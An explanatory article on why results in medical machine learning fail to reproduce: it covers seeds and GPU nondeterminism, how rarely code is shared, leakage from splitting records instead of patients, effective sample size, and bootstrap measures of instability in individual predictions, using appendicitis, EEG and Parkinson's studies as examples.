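# Reproducibility of machine learning results in medicine when the computing is fixed and patients vary

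## What can still change when the hardware, software and seed are fixed

A result in medical machine learning is reproducible if it comes out the same when someone repeats the work behind it. Machine learning here means fitting a computer model to the records of past patients to predict something about new ones, such as a diagnosis, a complication or death in hospital. Engineers can largely prevent differences caused by computing by keeping the machine, the software and the program's random choices constant. But patients differ from one another and change from day to day, and no study includes all of them, so a calculation that repeats exactly can still give a poor prediction for a new patient.

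In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) tested appendicitis models developed on 430 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, on 301 children at a hospital in Düsseldorf. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one model, a random forest, scored 0.96 in Regensburg and 0.85 in Düsseldorf at telling appendicitis from other causes of abdominal pain. For complicated appendicitis, meaning an abscess or a perforation, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

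This was not quite an exact rerun, because the team rewrote the original code in another programming language and used similar settings. A little of the gap may come from the rewriting. But the children also differed on most of the recorded variables, which rerunning the analysis on the Regensburg children alone would not have shown. In Regensburg, 57% had appendicitis and surgeons operated on 38%; in Düsseldorf, the figures were 76% and 81%. Ultrasound showed the appendix in 65% of the Regensburg children and 24% of the Düsseldorf ones. One input, blood flow in the appendix, was missing for every child in Düsseldorf.

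### Training and testing a clinical model

To train a model, researchers give an algorithm a table with a row for each patient, a column for each measurement and one for the outcome. The Regensburg table had 38 measurements, among them age, white blood cell count and the width of the appendix. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the outcomes reasonably well. A random forest does this by growing many decision trees, each from a random resample of the patients and random subsets of the measurements, and combining their votes. A starting number, called the random seed, determines the sequence these random choices come from, so the program repeats them when it is given the same seed.

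The method of diagnosis also depended on whether a child had surgery. For children who did, the diagnosis came from examining the removed tissue. For the others, the researchers counted a case as appendicitis if a clinical score reached 4 points and the appendix was at least 6 mm wide. Both the score and the width were inputs to the model. In Regensburg, where most children avoided surgery, a model could therefore do well partly by learning this rule. The rule would have helped less in Düsseldorf, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

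A model's performance on the patients it was trained on is misleadingly good, so researchers test it on others. In cross-validation, they repeatedly train on part of a dataset and test on the rest; the Regensburg scores come from ten such rounds, each leaving out a different tenth of the children. If one person contributes several records, researchers need a subject-wise split, which keeps all of that person's records in either the training set or the test set. In external validation, they test a finished model on patients from a separate study, site or period, as in Düsseldorf.

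The score in the appendicitis example is the area under the curve (AUC, also called the c-statistic). It measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. An AUC of 0.85 means that if one child with appendicitis and one without are picked at random, the model gives the child with appendicitis the higher score 85 times in 100. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 children given a 70% risk have the disease.

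A model can still rank cases well in a new place when it does worse on other measures. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on classifying medical images, trained a model on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. The AUC, which measures ranking, was still 0.949. Sensitivity, the share of pneumonias detected, was 99.4%, but specificity, the share of normal images correctly identified, was only 59.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two, was about 79%, where guessing gives 50%. Researchers also often report feature importance, a score for how much a model relies on an input variable. In the appendicitis study, the most important variables were much the same in both cities, even though the predictions were worse in one of them.

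### Three kinds of repetition

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines computational reproducibility as getting the same numbers from the same data, code and computing environment. Replicability is getting a consistent result when researchers repeat the study on newly collected data. Generalisability is how far a result applies in other settings, which for a model means how well it performs on patients, in places or at times unlike those it was trained on.

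Not everyone uses these terms this way. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020), in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, make the same distinction between reproducing and replicating, but they count a test in a new population as part of replication. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023), a chapter in a handbook edited by Colliot, treats reproducibility, replicability and repeatability as synonyms and distinguishes four types instead. It also warns that some authors have used the first two terms with opposite meanings. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, use three types. Han (2025), in *Challenges of reproducible AI in biomedical data science*, extends "reproducibility" to include consistent results across different datasets. Because usage varies, it is more useful to compare papers by what the researchers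 repeated than by the term they used.

| What someone repeats | Term | Other names for it |
|---|---|---|
| The same code on the same data and machine | Computational reproducibility | "Exact" in the imaging chapter; "technical" for Wu and colleagues |
| The same code with a new seed or a resample of the data | Effect of the seed or of the sample | "Statistical" for both |
| The same question with newly collected patients | Replicability | "Statistical" or "conceptual" in the imaging chapter, depending on how alike the patients are |
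| The same model in a different population | Generalisability | Part of replication for Beam and colleagues |
| The same measurement on the same person | Within-person variation, plus any error of the instrument | "Measurement reproducibility" in the imaging chapter |

### Making the program repeat itself

When the data, code, software versions, machine and seed are all constant, a program should produce the same numbers every time it runs. Keeping them constant takes care. Beam and colleagues point out that when a researcher sets no seed, the system often silently uses the date or time, and that software libraries have many other default settings that can change between versions. They also cite a finding that the choice of seed could inflate a model's estimated performance as much as twofold. That finding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, so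 it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a diagnostic model.

Fixing the seed may not be enough to make training repeatable on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that researchers use to train large networks. The seed controls the random draws but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A GPU divides a long sum among many small units working at once, and each adds its share to the total when it finishes, so the order varies from run to run. The order affects the total because computers round every intermediate result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Such differences accumulate over a long training run and produce a slightly different model.

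In *mlf-core*, Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues (2021) showed how to remove this variation with the software of the time. They trained a small image-recognition network five times under each of three set-ups: no seeds, seeds for every library, and seeds plus a ban on operations whose result depends on the order of addition. In TensorFlow, only the third set-up gave identical results on an ordinary processor, one GPU and several GPUs. They then trained a network to outline liver tumours on CT scans, ten times per set-up, and tested it on 13 held-out scans. With seeds alone, the estimated ratio of tumour to liver in the same scan still varied between runs. Adding the ban removed this variation, but the team first had to replace two standard operations that had no deterministic version.

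Even then, machines with different hardware produced different results, while two identical machines agreed exactly. Forcing determinism lengthened training in TensorFlow but made no significant difference to training time in PyTorch, another common library, on a single GPU. Heumos and colleagues' method was to set every seed, allow only deterministic algorithms, package the software environment in a container, log the hardware, and publish the code and settings. The software versions are now old, but the rounding problem remains, and Han still lists GPU arithmetic among the sources of variation that a seed can reduce but not remove.

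This applies mainly to training. Carter, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatic considerations for fostering reproducible research in artificial intelligence*, note that a finished model gives the same output every time it receives the same input, even if nobody could rebuild it exactly. So seeds matter little to a hospital running a frozen diagnostic model. Language models are an exception because they commonly choose their words by random sampling when they answer.

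An exact rerun also doesn't prove that the answer was right. The National Academies observe that if the code contains an error, running it again reproduces the error. A rerun does offer a chance to find such mistakes, including leakage, where information about the test patients enters training. The imaging chapter defends exact reproducibility mostly for this reason.

### How often outsiders can try

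Others can rerun a study only if they can get its code and data, and usually they can't. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,967 papers on clinical prediction models and found that 12.2% shared code. The share for 2025 was 15.8%. That year, it was 29.7% among papers citing TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline that explicitly covers code sharing, and 11.8% among those citing only the older TRIPOD guideline. Every paper in the review cited at least one of these guidelines, so the share across the whole field is probably somewhat lower.

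Shared code often lacks what is needed to rerun it. Sounack and colleagues used a language model to inspect 380 code repositories, and its output agreed fairly well with human reviewers' judgements on a sample. Only 21.6% of the repositories pinned the versions of the software they depended on, and 8.4% documented the hardware. Of the 286 that involved random steps, 64.3% fixed the seed, and rerunning the others might give different results even for the people who wrote the code.

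Wu and colleagues estimated from a keyword search that 74% of papers on AI in health care either relied on private data or did not share code. A hand check of 30 papers suggests that the search misses some public data, since it found public data in 33% of them when the true figure was 50%. The 74% is therefore likely too high, though both methods found shared code in only 23% of the 30 papers. *Machine Learning Models in Sepsis Outcome Prediction for ICU Patients* reviewed 19 studies and found that two gave open access to code or processed data.

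Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing patient data. Carter and colleagues mention that someone can reconstruct a face from an MRI scan of the head. One way around this is to move the code to the data. *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG* describes the 2025 PhysioNet Challenge, in which teams competed to recognise a parasitic infection from heart tracings. Teams had to submit their training code as well as their trained models, and the organisers ran the training themselves and tested the results on recordings that the teams never saw.

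### What the settings leave free

Suppose all of this has gone well. Write the model's prediction for a patient as

f(D, s, x)

where D is the set of training patients with their outcomes, s is the seed, and x is the patient's measurements at one moment. The letter f stands for everything the engineers have frozen: code, software versions, processor. With s fixed as well, each combination of D and x gives exactly one number. But D and x can still change. And a published score, such as an AUC, depends on two further things that do not appear in the brackets at all: which patients were in the test set, and what happened to them.

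The first thing that can change is D, the training sample. The Regensburg training set held about 51 children with complicated appendicitis, 11.9% of 430. If that is the true rate, another sample of 430 from the same population would usually contain between 38 and 64 such children, and they would be different children. For a three-year-old with an unusual ultrasound, one sample might include four similar toddlers with a perforation and another might include none. The two resulting models would give this child different risks, even with the same code and seed. Training-sample instability is this change in a patient's prediction when researchers retrain the model on a different sample from the same population.

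The choice of test patients changes the score even when the model's prediction for each patient is fixed. Marcinkevičs and colleagues estimated this effect by the bootstrap, which means redrawing the test patients at random many times and recalculating the score each time. With all 301 Düsseldorf children, the random forest's AUC was 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The team then added four fifths of these children to D, retrained the model and tested it on the remaining fifth, about 60 children, of whom perhaps 14 did not have appendicitis. The AUC was 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Given that uncertainty, the gain of 0.02 is too small to show whether local training data helped or these 60 children were slightly easier to classify.

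The input x also depends on when it was measured. Caffeine affects functional MRI, a scan that tracks brain activity through blood flow, so the same healthy person can give a model different inputs before and after a cup of coffee. Within-person variation is change like this over hours, days or weeks, without a lasting change in health. Between-person variation consists of lasting differences between people in biology, disease or response to treatment. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of a measurement's total variance that comes from differences between people. If a blood marker has a variance of 9 between people and 3 within each person, its ICC is 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75.

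Timing may also matter for sick patients, although their disease is changing too. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* includes a model that predicted death from age, sex and three routine blood markers. In one group of patients followed over time, its AUC was 0.88 at the earliest time point and 0.80 at the two later ones. The confidence intervals were wide (0.69 to 1.00 and 0.59 to 1.00), so this example illustrates a possible decline but is hardly evidence of one.

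The patient population changed between Regensburg and Düsseldorf, and such a change can worsen results much more than it did there. The skin cancer model in *NeuroPlast*, trained on images from Vienna, found only 45.2% of melanomas there and 18.6% in Barcelona. For this reason, the organisers of the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge kept one of three hospital systems hidden from the competing teams. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* reports that algorithms that were good in one system could be poor in another. Performance does not always drop much. In *Machine learning score to predict in-hospital outcomes*, a model for cardiac intensive care had an AUC of 0.90 in its original patients and 0.88 in eight new centres, but the second figure depends on very few events, because only 12 of the 294 new patients had a major adverse event.

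Those 12 events also illustrate how chance affects the outcome. Suppose each of the 294 patients really had a 4.1% risk. If the same patients could repeat the same hospital stay, with identical measurements on admission, the number of events would usually range from 5 to 19, and different patients would have them. The model's predictions would stay the same, but its AUC would change. The National Academies call such uncertainty irreducible when it comes from random processes in the system under study. In practice, it is hard to know how much of the apparent chance is real and how much comes from factors nobody measured.

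### "Human variability" as an explanation

*Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results* (Vos, van Eijk and colleagues, 2024) describes "inherent variability in human biology" as a key factor that often complicates results even under the same hardware and software settings, and proposes training a model many times with different seeds as a remedy. The claim about variability is right in general, but it covers several different things. Lasting differences between people affect D, the test set and the move to a new population. Day-to-day change in one person affects x. Chance in the outcome would remain even if all patients were biologically alike.

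In their experiments, Vos and colleagues varied the seed and the way they divided the data, and the ranking of important variables changed. When they reran published code from schizophrenia trials with new seeds, the overall balanced accuracy hardly changed, from 0.737 to 0.735, while results for some subgroups differed more. This is useful evidence about seeds and splits, but it can't show that biology caused the instability. The team saw similar shifts in datasets about cars, glass and diamonds, which suggests that much of the instability had other causes.

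The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Averaging over many seeds does not correct for a blood sample taken on an unusual day. Repeating the blood test can help with that, but it does not make up for a training set with too few cases of perforated appendix.

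## Splitting the data by patient and counting patients in the error bars

The appendicitis table had one row for each child. Many medical datasets have dozens or hundreds of rows for each person, because researchers cut a long recording into short windows, a scan into slices or a blood smear into single cells. Each row is then labeled with that person's diagnosis. If rows from one person end up in both the training set and the test set, the test score can be far too high. Even if they don't, the test set provides much less evidence than the same number of rows from different people would.

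### Why one person's recordings look alike

Data from the same person are alike partly because of biology, such as the pitch of a voice or the thickness of a skull, and partly because of equipment, such as the person's own phone or the noise of one scanner. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) measured this resemblance in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They recorded 15 people on four days spread over 199 days and computed 630 features for every two-second window. On average, lasting differences between people made up 70% of a feature's variance, and the day of recording only 2%. A classifier trained to tell the 15 people apart on the first day had a balanced accuracy of 75% on the last, compared with 7% for guessing. The team did not remove noisy windows, so some of what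 identifies a person may come from the recording and not the brain.

A model can use such a fingerprint to get a diagnosis right without learning anything about the disease. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. The rule "slow walkers have Parkinson's" is right for the fastest and the slowest person and wrong for the other two, which is no better than guessing. But if each person contributes ten measurements and a program splits all 40 at random into training and test sets, a model can score 100% just by learning that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means Parkinson's. It has learned to recognise these four people, which would not help it diagnose a fifth. This is called identity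 learning, or identity confounding.

### Splitting by person, step by step

A record-wise split assigns each row to the training or test set at random, whoever it came from. Grouped cross-validation uses subject-wise splits, which keep each person's rows together. With 50 patients, 200 recordings each and five folds, the procedure is:

1. Give every patient one unique identifier.
2. Divide the 50 identifiers into five groups of ten, with a similar share of sick patients in each.
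3. Set aside the 2,000 recordings of one group and train on the other 8,000. Scaling, filling in missing values, choosing variables and tuning settings must all use only the 40 training patients, and any split made for tuning must also be by patient.
4. Predict the outcome for the ten held-out patients. If a clinic needs one answer per patient, average each patient's 200 predictions first.
5. Repeat for the other four groups, so that every patient is in the test set once.
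6. Repeat everything with new random groups.

Splitting by patient can fail unnoticed. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* describes a dataset that uses the same identifiers in its folders for depressed and healthy people, so a program would treat two people as one. Conversely, a patient with two identifiers can end up on both sides of the split.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, found that shuffling the rows does not change the groups made by GroupKFold, a data-splitting tool in the scikit-learn library. GroupKFold assigns people to groups by how many rows they have, and ten shuffles all produced the same groups. When people have equal numbers of rows, the grouping depends on how the computer orders ties, which can differ between machines. In their data, tie order alone moved the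 AUC between 0.76 and 0.81. They switched to StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling on, which produced ten different groupings.

Leave-one-subject-out testing is the extreme case, where each group is a single person. It leaves the most data for training, but one person is either sick or healthy, and calculating an AUC requires both. Researchers therefore pool the predictions from all the folds, which assumes that scores from differently trained models are comparable. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Gaël Varoquaux argues against both leaving out one subject at a time and pooling predictions. He recommends repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data. That is good advice when there are enough people, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis had only eight healthy participants. Some of their test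 folds contained just one or two of them, and they pooled the predictions across folds.

### How much a record-wise split inflates results

Saeb and colleagues first compared the two splits on phone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, with 10,299 windows in total. With a subject-wise split, a random forest's error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. With a record-wise split, the error was about 2% however many people they used. It was lower because the training data already included examples of how the same people walk and sit. Unlike in the walking-speed problem, identifying the person did not reveal the answer, because everyone did all six activities.

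Their simulation is closer to diagnosis. Each simulated person had a disease effect, a personal offset that never changed, and noise that varied from record to record. The team measured the true error on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, but the record-wise estimate was much too low, especially with few people. The team also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction, and found that 28 had split by record. Among the 47 papers that gave a usable error figure, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. The papers studied different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

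Studies that change only the split are better evidence. Datta and Miranda Soberanis did this with 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, used 4,173 four-second EEG windows from 121 children. Ugail and colleagues used EEG from 63 people, about half of whom had depression. *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype* compares the splits on image patches from 478 lung cancer patients. Its comparison is less clean because the original test used one fixed split and the new one used five folds.

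| Study | Task and model | Measure | Record-wise | Subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and Miranda Soberanis | Parkinson's from voice, regression | AUC | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Ugail and colleagues | Depression from EEG, regression | AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | ADHD from EEG, support vector machine | Accuracy | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | ADHD from EEG, convolutional network | Accuracy | 75.2% | 72.7% |
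| *Tumor-area mitosis proportion* | Lung cancer patches, convolutional network | AUC | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The inflation varies a lot, so nobody can correct a published record-wise score by subtracting a standard amount. In the lung cancer data, only 67 of the 478 patients had patches in both the training and test sets, so a model could gain little from recognising patients. In the ADHD study, the support vector machine used the strength of the signal in different frequency bands, the kind of feature that Ugail and colleagues found identified people well. The convolutional network used the raw signal, and its score fell much less when the data were split by patient. Both models had an AUC of 0.72 on new children, so it is safer to conclude that the network made less use of identity than that such networks generalise better, as Geethapriya and Pattabiraman suggest.

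In the worst case, a model's apparent accuracy disappears when the data are split by patient. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also predicted the severity of Parkinson's in 42 patients from about 140 voice recordings per patient. The model explained 11% of the variation in severity with a record-wise split, but with a subject-wise split it did slightly worse than predicting the average score for every new patient.

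### Which split suits which use

The three signed opinions in Little and colleagues' article disagree. Max Little objects that if each person's recordings form their own cluster, leaving a person out also removes that cluster from training. The training and test data then have different distributions, and the model may score badly because its training data lacked part of the pattern. Little adds that a subject-wise split does nothing about other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger, a model can detect age, and the result will look sound because the split was "correct". Little suggests trying both splits and, if their results differ, looking for the confound and fixing it.

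Varoquaux argues that the split should depend on the model's intended use. If the model will diagnose new patients, all of a patient's records should go in either the training set or the test set. If it will forecast the course of a patient whose history it already has, that patient's earlier records should go in the training set and later ones in the test set. Saeb's team agrees, and points out that splitting records at random is wrong even for forecasting, because it trains the model on records from the patient's future.

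For diagnosis, Varoquaux and Saeb's team have the better argument. The handicap Little describes is real, but a model has the same handicap with a new patient in a clinic, so a fair test should include it. Little's point does show that a subject-wise score from 20 people may understate how well the same method could do after training on 2,000. The warning about age applies however the data are split.

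### A test for identity learning

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, found a way to measure identity learning directly:

1. Split the records at random, ignoring who they came from.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of one person's records get the same new label.
3. Train on the shuffled labels and calculate the AUC on the test records, using the same shuffled labels.
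4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 1,000).

Shuffling the labels between people removes any link between the recordings and the disease. But each person still has the same label in the training and test sets, so a model that recognises people can still predict their labels. If it can't recognise anyone, the shuffled AUCs will centre on 0.5, and a higher centre comes from recognising people. If the model has also learned something about the disease, its AUC with the real labels should be higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

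They applied this to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's. With voice recordings from 22 men, half of them with the disease, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The real AUC fell in the middle of them, so the high score was no evidence of a disease signal. With finger-tapping data from 22 men, the real AUC was in the upper tail of the shuffled AUCs, which suggests that tapping carried some signal. Larger groups of people are harder to tell apart, so the shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people rose to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, but they stayed above 0.5.

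The test needs one fixed diagnosis per person, so it does not directly suit conditions that come and go. Anyone with the data can split by person instead, so the test is most useful for showing a doubtful author or reviewer how much of a record-wise score comes from recognizing people. Ugail and colleagues made the same point by training a classifier only to identify people and looking up the diagnosis of whoever it named, which gave an AUC of 1.00 for depression.

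### Other leaks

Identity learning is one form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious link between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They list eight types:

- having no separate test set
- preprocessing the training and test data together
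- choosing variables on both together
- duplicate records
- inputs that give away the outcome, such as blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure
- forecasting models tested on data older than their training data
- dependence between training and test records, which includes sharing patients
- a test set that does not represent the population of interest

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list on Princeton University's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The true number of affected papers is probably higher, since most of the underlying reviews checked papers and not code.

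Leaks that involve the diagnosis can inflate results as much as having the same patients in the training and test sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity per blood sample and one sample from each of 59 people, so a model could not gain by recognizing patients. The AUC was 0.998 when they used all 59 people to pick the 50 measurements most related to diagnosis and then cross-validated, but 0.711 when they picked the measurements inside each training fold. Picking the most variable measurements, without using the diagnosis, did not inflate the AUC.

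### Test patients are a sample too

Splitting the data by patient removes a bias, but the uncertainty from testing on few patients remains. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman trained their network with five different seeds, and its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across seeds. Across the ten groups of 12 or 13 children, the standard deviation was 9.3 points. Averaging the ten groups reduces that to a standard error of about 2.9 points (9.3/√10), nearly six times the standard deviation across seeds. Training with a thousand more seeds would average out the variation between seeds but leave the standard error at about 2.9 points, because there would still be only 121 children.

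Sampling error is easy to underestimate even with one record per patient. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (Yang and Zhao, 2026), one model classified 118 of 120 held-out records correctly, or 98.3%, for which the exact 95% interval is 94.1% to 99.8%. Another model classified all 46 records correctly in a smaller test, and the interval still extends down to 92.3%.

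Several records per patient make it worse. Let each patient have m records, let r be the correlation between two records of the same patient, and let σ² be the variance of a single record. The sum of one patient's records has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which statisticians also use to plan trials that randomise whole clinics or classes. Dividing the total number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would carry the same information.

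With 50 patients, 200 recordings each and a within-patient correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The 10,000 recordings are therefore equivalent to 10,000/100.5, or about 100, independent ones. If the model's accuracy is 80%, treating the recordings as independent gives a 95% interval of 79.2% to 80.8%. The correct interval is roughly 72% to 88%.

| Patients | Recordings each | Total | Effective sample size (r = 0.5) |
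|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

After about ten recordings per patient, more recordings from the same patients add almost nothing to the effective sample size. It can't exceed the number of patients divided by r, the correlation between recordings from the same patient.

The r in this formula must be calculated for the quantity being averaged. For accuracy, that quantity is whether each prediction was right, so the 70% that Ugail and colleagues found for EEG features does not apply. In the ADHD study, with about 34 windows per child, the spread between groups of children implies an r of roughly 0.5 for the network and 0.1 for the support vector machine. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but r evidently depends on the model as well as the data. *Model validation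 in machine learning* (2026) notes that r is rarely known precisely and advises treating the number of patients as the main measure of sample size.

The effective sample size is even smaller when patients have unequal numbers of records. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol* uses a version of the formula that replaces m with m(1 + cv²), where m is now the average number of records and cv is the standard deviation of the number of records divided by that average. If the 50 patients had 200 recordings on average with a standard deviation of 100, the effective sample size would fall from 100 to 80.

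### Resampling whole patients

The design effect suits averages such as accuracy. For an AUC, or when r is unknown, the bootstrap, which the appendicitis team used, is easier, but it should draw whole patients rather than single recordings. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests models on decisions from patients' health records, describes this method. With 50 test patients, each round draws 50 at random with replacement, so some are drawn more than once and about 18 are not drawn at all. Each time a patient is drawn, all of their recordings are added to the sample. After a few thousand rounds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores give the 95% interval.

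When there are few sick or few healthy patients, drawing the two groups separately ensures that every resample contains both. To compare two models, researchers can score both on the same drawn patients and record the difference each time. The DeLong test, a standard way to compare AUCs, cannot replace this resampling when patients have several images each. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) explains that the test assumes independent observations, and several images of one patient are not independent.

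Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, tested these methods on simulated data with no real effect, where a sound test should find an effect about 5% of the time. Each simulated study had 20, 40 or 80 people with 8 to 30 windows each, and every method used the same subject-wise split. Treating windows as independent produced a false finding in 70% to 80% of studies, and resampling windows was about as bad. Resampling people lowered the rate to between 10% and 17%. That is still too high, because the method treats the predictions as fixed and ignores how they would change if the model were retrained on other people. Accounting for that change requires bootstrap retraining.

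Alve's own method did best, with false-finding rates of 2.5% to 10%, though each rate rests on only 40 to 60 simulated studies. It shuffles the diagnoses among people, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues do, but keeps the split subject-wise, so a high score can't come from recognising people. It then reruns the whole analysis, including the choice of model, for every shuffle. Picking the best of eight models before shuffling raised the false-finding rate from 4% to 24%.

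Alve predicted depression from real phone data, using 1,938 windows from 38 students. Seven of the students had depression. The AUC was 0.64, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.86, and the shuffling test gave no clear evidence of a signal (p = 0.17). With only seven depressed students, almost any result would have been uncertain.

### Signs that a paper counted records

Papers often don't say how they split the data. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed cut scans into slices or patches, and that few of those using convolutional networks on them reported splitting by person. Some clues are still visible from outside:

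- The methods section says that the researchers "randomly split" the images or recordings, or there are more folds than patients. Saeb and colleagues used both as criteria for a record-wise split.
- The paper gives the number of test images but not the number of test patients.
- The results hardly vary between repeats. For Ugail and colleagues, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0004 with the record-wise split and 0.045 with the subject-wise one.
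- The error bars come from different seeds on the same test patients.

A reader can also check a confidence interval with a calculator. For an accuracy p from N independent cases, the 95% interval is about p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). In the ADHD study, the support vector machine's record-wise accuracy was 90.0%, with an interval of 89.1% to 90.9%. The formula gives exactly that interval with N = 4,173 windows. With N = 121 children, the interval would be about 85% to 95%, still centred on 90.0%. Accuracy fell to 65.6% when the model was tested on children who were not in the training data.

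## Separating the effect of the seed from the effect of who was sampled

The intervals in the previous section describe a model's score over a group of patients. They do not show whether the model would have given one patient a similar risk if the researchers had used another seed or recruited other people for training. To find out, researchers hold the patient's measurements x constant in f(D, s, x) and change the seed s or the training patients D. They have to compare the predictions patient by patient because two models with the same AUC can disagree widely about one person.

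Researchers became interested in the effect of the seed fairly recently. In *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation*, Renard, Guedria and colleagues (2020) listed the dataset and the random steps of training as separate sources of variation in networks that outline organs and tumours. They knew of only one conference paper on the random steps in that field.

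### Retraining in two arms

In the first arm, researchers train the model many times on the same patients and change only the seed. In a neural network, the seed sets the starting weights and the order in which the network trains on small batches of patients. A logistic regression fitted with a standard deterministic solver has no random steps, so every run gives the same model.

In the second arm, they change the patients. Few teams can recruit a second cohort just for this, so they use the bootstrap. The previous section used it to redraw the test patients, which needs no retraining. Here it redraws the training patients, and each redraw needs a new model. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, set out seven steps for a dataset of n patients:

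1. Use the finished model to predict every patient's risk.
2. Draw n patients from the dataset at random, with replacement.
3. Build a new model from this bootstrap sample, repeating everything the team did the first time, including choosing variables, filling in missing values and tuning.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
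6. Put all the predictions in one table, with a row for each patient.
7. Summarise the spread in each row and plot it against the original prediction.

If patients have several records each, step 2 should draw patients with all their records. Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. A team that tried 30 variables and kept eight must repeat the selection from all 30 for each bootstrap model, or the spread will look too small.

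The bootstrap can only redraw patients already in the study, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may underestimate the true instability when the dataset is small or unrepresentative. It can also overestimate instability, because each patient is in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, and a very flexible model may memorise patients when they are in its sample and not when they are left out. Predicting for a separate group of patients, whom no model trained on, avoids this overestimate.

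### Measuring how far one patient's prediction moves

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.20, five retrained models give the same patient 0.12, 0.16, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.31, and doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 0.15. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) describes two measures that compare the retrained models with the original. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) adds two that compare the retrained models with one another.

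| Measure | Calculation | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) | Average distance of the retrained predictions from the original | (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.11)/5 = 0.06 |
| Classification instability index | Share of retrained models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold from the original | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Empirical prediction interval width | 97.5th percentile of the retrained predictions minus the 2.5th | Just under 0.19 |
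| Empirical decision flip rate | Share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about treatment | 4/10 = 0.40 |

With B retrained models, where p̂ᵢ is the original prediction for patient i and p̂ᵦᵢ is the prediction of retrained model b, the first measure is

MAPEᵢ = (1/B) × Σ |p̂ᵦᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

The "error" here is the distance from the original model's prediction, not from the patient's true risk, which is known only in simulations. The flip rate can look alarming next to the classification index because it counts pairs of models. If 27 of 100 models classify a patient as needing treatment and 73 do not, 27 × 73 = 1,971 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.40. The highest possible rate is slightly above 0.5, when the models split evenly.

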